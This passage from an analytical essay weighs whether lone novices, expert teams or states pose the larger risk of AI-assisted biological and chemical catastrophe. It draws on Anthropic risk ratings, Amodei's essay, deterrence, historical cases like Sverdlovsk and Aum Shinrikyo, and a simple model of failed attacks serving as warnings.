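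Novices could well outnumber teams by a wide margin. The GovAI model includes 20 million science graduates, while very few groups have both a laboratory and the intention to commit mass murder. Which group accounts for more of the expected harm depends on how many of those graduates would attempt an attack and how much more dangerous a team's weapon would be.

### Expert teams and novel weapons

Anthropic analyses the danger from expert teams separately from the danger that novices will obtain known weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, the company considers moderately resourced groups that use AI to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. AI would act somewhat like a team of world-class specialists who propose ideas, design experiments and improve the results. Anthropic is mainly concerned with established weapons programmes for now,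 but plans to consider smaller groups and individuals if AI becomes capable enough.

Such a catastrophe would require three unlikely events. A well-resourced group would have to attempt the work despite international bans, succeed in making the weapon, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

Unlikely sequences can still contribute a lot of expected harm. If each of the three steps had a 5% chance in a given year, assuming the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in 8,000 chance. If the resulting weapon would kill 100 million people, the expected harm would be 12,500 deaths a year, close to the GovAI estimate of 14,000 for lone actors with AI. The figure would be 800 with a 2% chance at each step and 100,000 with a 10% chance. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to choose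 between 2% and 10%, or therefore to say with confidence whether teams or lone actors are the larger biological danger.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty, one step above its "very low but not negligible" rating for novices with known weapons. This is only weak evidence against the fifth premise, because the ratings cover Anthropic's own models with their safeguards in place, and the strictest safeguards target help with known weapons. The rating for novices may be lower because Anthropic has reduced the danger from them more successfully, rather than because they were less dangerous to begin with.

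The ratings are also out of date. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but higher than in its previous report.

### Seizing power and causing destruction

Both sides of this debate sometimes cite Amodei's essay. After discussing terrorists and disturbed loners, Amodei writes that people should worry, "likely substantially more so", about the use of AI to seize or keep power, probably by larger and more established actors. The examples include governments using AI for surveillance and repression, and a country using swarms of autonomous drones to defeat its rivals. At worst, the result could be a worldwide dictatorship.

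This is consistent with the concern about small actors. A footnote in the essay explains that to seize power, one actor has to become stronger than everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the greatest concern. But weak actors can cause destruction if it is much easier to cause than to prevent. Defenders then have to deal with the most numerous threats, which are likely to be small.

Amodei's support for the fifth premise therefore depends on what counts as harm. He rejects the premise if it covers all misuse of AI, but leans towards it if it covers only deliberate mass killing. A permanent dictatorship might kill fewer people than a pandemic while doing more damage to survivors' lives, and a measure of expected deaths would leave out most of that damage.

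The reasoning in the footnote shows that small actors can be important, but not that they account for most of the destruction. States can also use attacks that are easy to carry out and hard to stop, and they have more resources to attack with. We would need a further reason to think that states would hold back before concluding that small actors matter most.

### Deterrence

The usual reason is that states can be deterred. A government has territory, citizens and leaders to lose, so the threat of retaliation gives it a strong reason not to start a plague. A contagious disease would also reach its own population. Amodei argues that an international agreement on biological weapons may be achievable because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Threats have much less effect on a lone attacker who expects to die or hopes never to be identified.

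Deterrence is a good reason to expect few deliberate releases by states, but it would have to be extremely effective to outweigh a large difference in damage. In the example of the organisation that kills a million people once a century, deterrence would have to reduce its attacks to one every 100,000 years before it caused as few expected deaths as the lone attackers. If AI enabled a lone attacker to kill a million people too, a much smaller difference in restraint would make lone attackers the greater danger.

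Deterrence also does not prevent accidents. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, seven years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Anthropic says there is credible evidence that secret weapons programmes still exist. If AI made these programmes more productive, more dangerous material could escape, even if no government intended to use it.

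Some expert teams fall between states and lone attackers. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, money and premises, but its leader hoped for an apocalyptic war. A group like that has some of a state's strength without a state's reasons for restraint, so deterrence is a poor reason to ignore it.

### Failures as warnings

When there are many weak attackers, most of them fail. This helps defenders, because a failed attempt can reveal a method, a supplier or a gap in security before anyone succeeds.

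Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d. An attempt then ends in success, in a failure that defenders notice, or in a failure that they miss. Attempts that they miss change nothing, so the chance that a success comes before any warning is:

chance of no warning = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

If defenders notice one failure in ten, the results are as follows.

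| Chance of success per attempt | Failures before a success, on average | Chance that a success comes without warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 | 91% |

AI that makes attackers more competent therefore increases the number of successes and removes many of the failures that would have warned defenders. If AI instead made attempts ten times as frequent without improving them, defenders would be as likely to receive a warning but would have a tenth of the time to act on it.

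Warnings help most when harm builds up over many attacks. A software company can fix a flaw after thieves have exploited it a few times, and the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' models cited the risk of detection as one reason attackers would not make many more attempts. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and that the early ones would give the authorities a chance to stop the rest.

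Defenders also have to understand what they have seen. Aum Shinrikyo attacked Matsumoto with sarin nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, but the police at first suspected a local man who had reported the incident, so even a successful attack failed to serve as a warning.

One successful attack with a contagious disease may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Failed attempts can save lives if they lead governments to screen DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment before anyone succeeds. But Anthropic warns that such rare catastrophes give few early signs and that people cannot learn to prevent them by trial and error. Catching the attacker after a release has started an epidemic may prevent another attack, but it will not stop the disease from spreading.
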